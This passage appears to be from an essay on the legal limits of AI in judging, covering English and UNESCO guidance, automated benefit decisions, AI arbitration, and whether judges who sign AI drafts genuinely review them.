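England and Wales rely on guidance, and the version that the senior judiciary issued in October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. It lists summarising text among the potentially useful tasks for AI, so it permits the summaries that Meliniotis would forbid. It recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge can't verify, although American judges report research as one of their main uses of AI.

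The guidance doesn't generally require judges to disclose that they used AI, but some do. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a tax case, Judge Christopher McNall said that he had used AI to summarise documents and that the evaluation was entirely his own.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts on using AI in December 2025. Their fifteen principles include human oversight and accountability, and they say AI should support judges rather than replace them. The guidelines aren't binding, but they may influence countries that have no rules of their own.

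The European and English rules allow a judge to believe an AI system to some extent, but give its conclusions no legal authority. Legislatures have sometimes gone further. Kerr cites an Australian law on business names under which a computer program's decision counts as the decision of a government agency. The algorithm that sets instalments for English money claims is another example. In both cases, the system's output takes legal effect without a person deciding first.

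Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, accepts this kind of automation when the stakes are low, the question is simple, and people can appeal to a human reasonably soon. His examples include fishing licences. None of these conditions requires the software to understand what it is deciding.

Simple automation can still do harm if officials change the rules to suit the software. Sales describes *Johnson* (2020), a case about Universal Credit. This British benefit falls as a claimant's monthly earnings rise. The regulations counted wages in the month they arrived so that the calculation could stay automatic. When payday fell on a weekend, some people received two months' wages in one assessment period and lost much of their benefit. The government argued that the system needed a simple rule, but the Court of Appeal held that the result was irrational. The software had applied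 the regulations correctly, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

### When the parties choose a machine

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles only two-party construction disputes decided on documents. According to Meliniotis, it summarises the parties' submissions, analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator trained by the association then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues it.

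Legally, then, the parties receive an award from a person. If the arbitrator really evaluates the draft, the association's approach is closer to the evidence view than the product's name suggests. Meliniotis gives no results from actual cases. The most useful would be how often arbitrators change the outcome, rather than just the wording, and how long they spend on each file.

If parties agreed to let an AI system decide their dispute with no human involved, the winner could make three arguments for enforcing the decision in an English court. Meliniotis thinks all three would probably fail, though no reported case has tested them.

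The winner could say that the decision is an arbitration award. But under the Arbitration Act 1996 an arbitrator's authority is personal, and Meliniotis argues that a program can't hold that authority because it isn't a person. A court might respond by appointing a human arbitrator.

Alternatively, the winner could call the decision an expert determination, like an accountant's binding valuation of a company. English courts rarely interfere with these, and the expert can be a firm. Meliniotis answers that a firm's work still comes from people with professional skill and accountability, and that a program is a tool rather than an expert. His argument about accountability is more convincing than his argument from the dictionary definition of "expert", since courts could extend the word's meaning if they saw a good reason.

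The winner's best argument is that the parties simply made a contract. Borrowers often agree to pay interest at a fixed margin above the Bank of England's base rate, and courts enforce the result even though no tribunal chose the figure. Two companies could also agree to pay whatever amount an AI system produces. Meliniotis replies that the base rate is a public fact, whereas the system would be deciding who was right. That difference is real, but it doesn't show why companies that understand the risk shouldn't be free to take it, since they could lawfully settle the same dispute by tossing a coin.

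### Whether a signature secures real judgment

Most of these rules depend on a person who can reject the system's output. That person's review might be minimal, as in a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency that Pasquale describes. A Google AI service would draft rulings on disputed claims, cutting the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

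Five minutes isn't long enough to check much, since a 40-minute hearing at normal speaking speed produces about 6,000 words, which take roughly 24 minutes to read. A referee who conducted the hearing herself might remember enough to spot a mistake, but one who didn't would have to trust the draft's account of the evidence. The procedure also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A reviewing court in Nevada can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so some factual mistakes could survive an appeal.

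Australian law requires more of decision-makers. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider submissions about whether a site near a planned bridge was sacred to Aboriginal women. He relied on a summary, and the Federal Court held that this wasn't enough because the statute required him to form his own view. Justice Susan Kiefel said that someone who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view". People had written this summary, so the objection applies to human assistants as well as to AI.

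In *Carrascalao* (2017), the same court inferred from the timing that a minister hadn't given two people's cases the consideration the law required before cancelling their visas. He had spent at most 43 minutes with more than 700 pages of material, and reading it all in that time would have meant reading over 16 pages a minute.

A court could apply similar reasoning to a judge who signs a long AI draft after four minutes, if it had a record of the time spent and a legal duty to enforce. American law offers less help because, as Pasquale notes, it emphasizes whether an agency has explained its decision. A language model can supply an explanation even if no one has considered the case.

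He also discusses the law professor Adam Samaha, who has considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials but doubts that they would work well. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and to prove, and even random audits cost money. A court could avoid part of this problem by planting errors in drafts and checking whether its judges catch them before signing. It could do this without defining thought or knowing what a judge was thinking.
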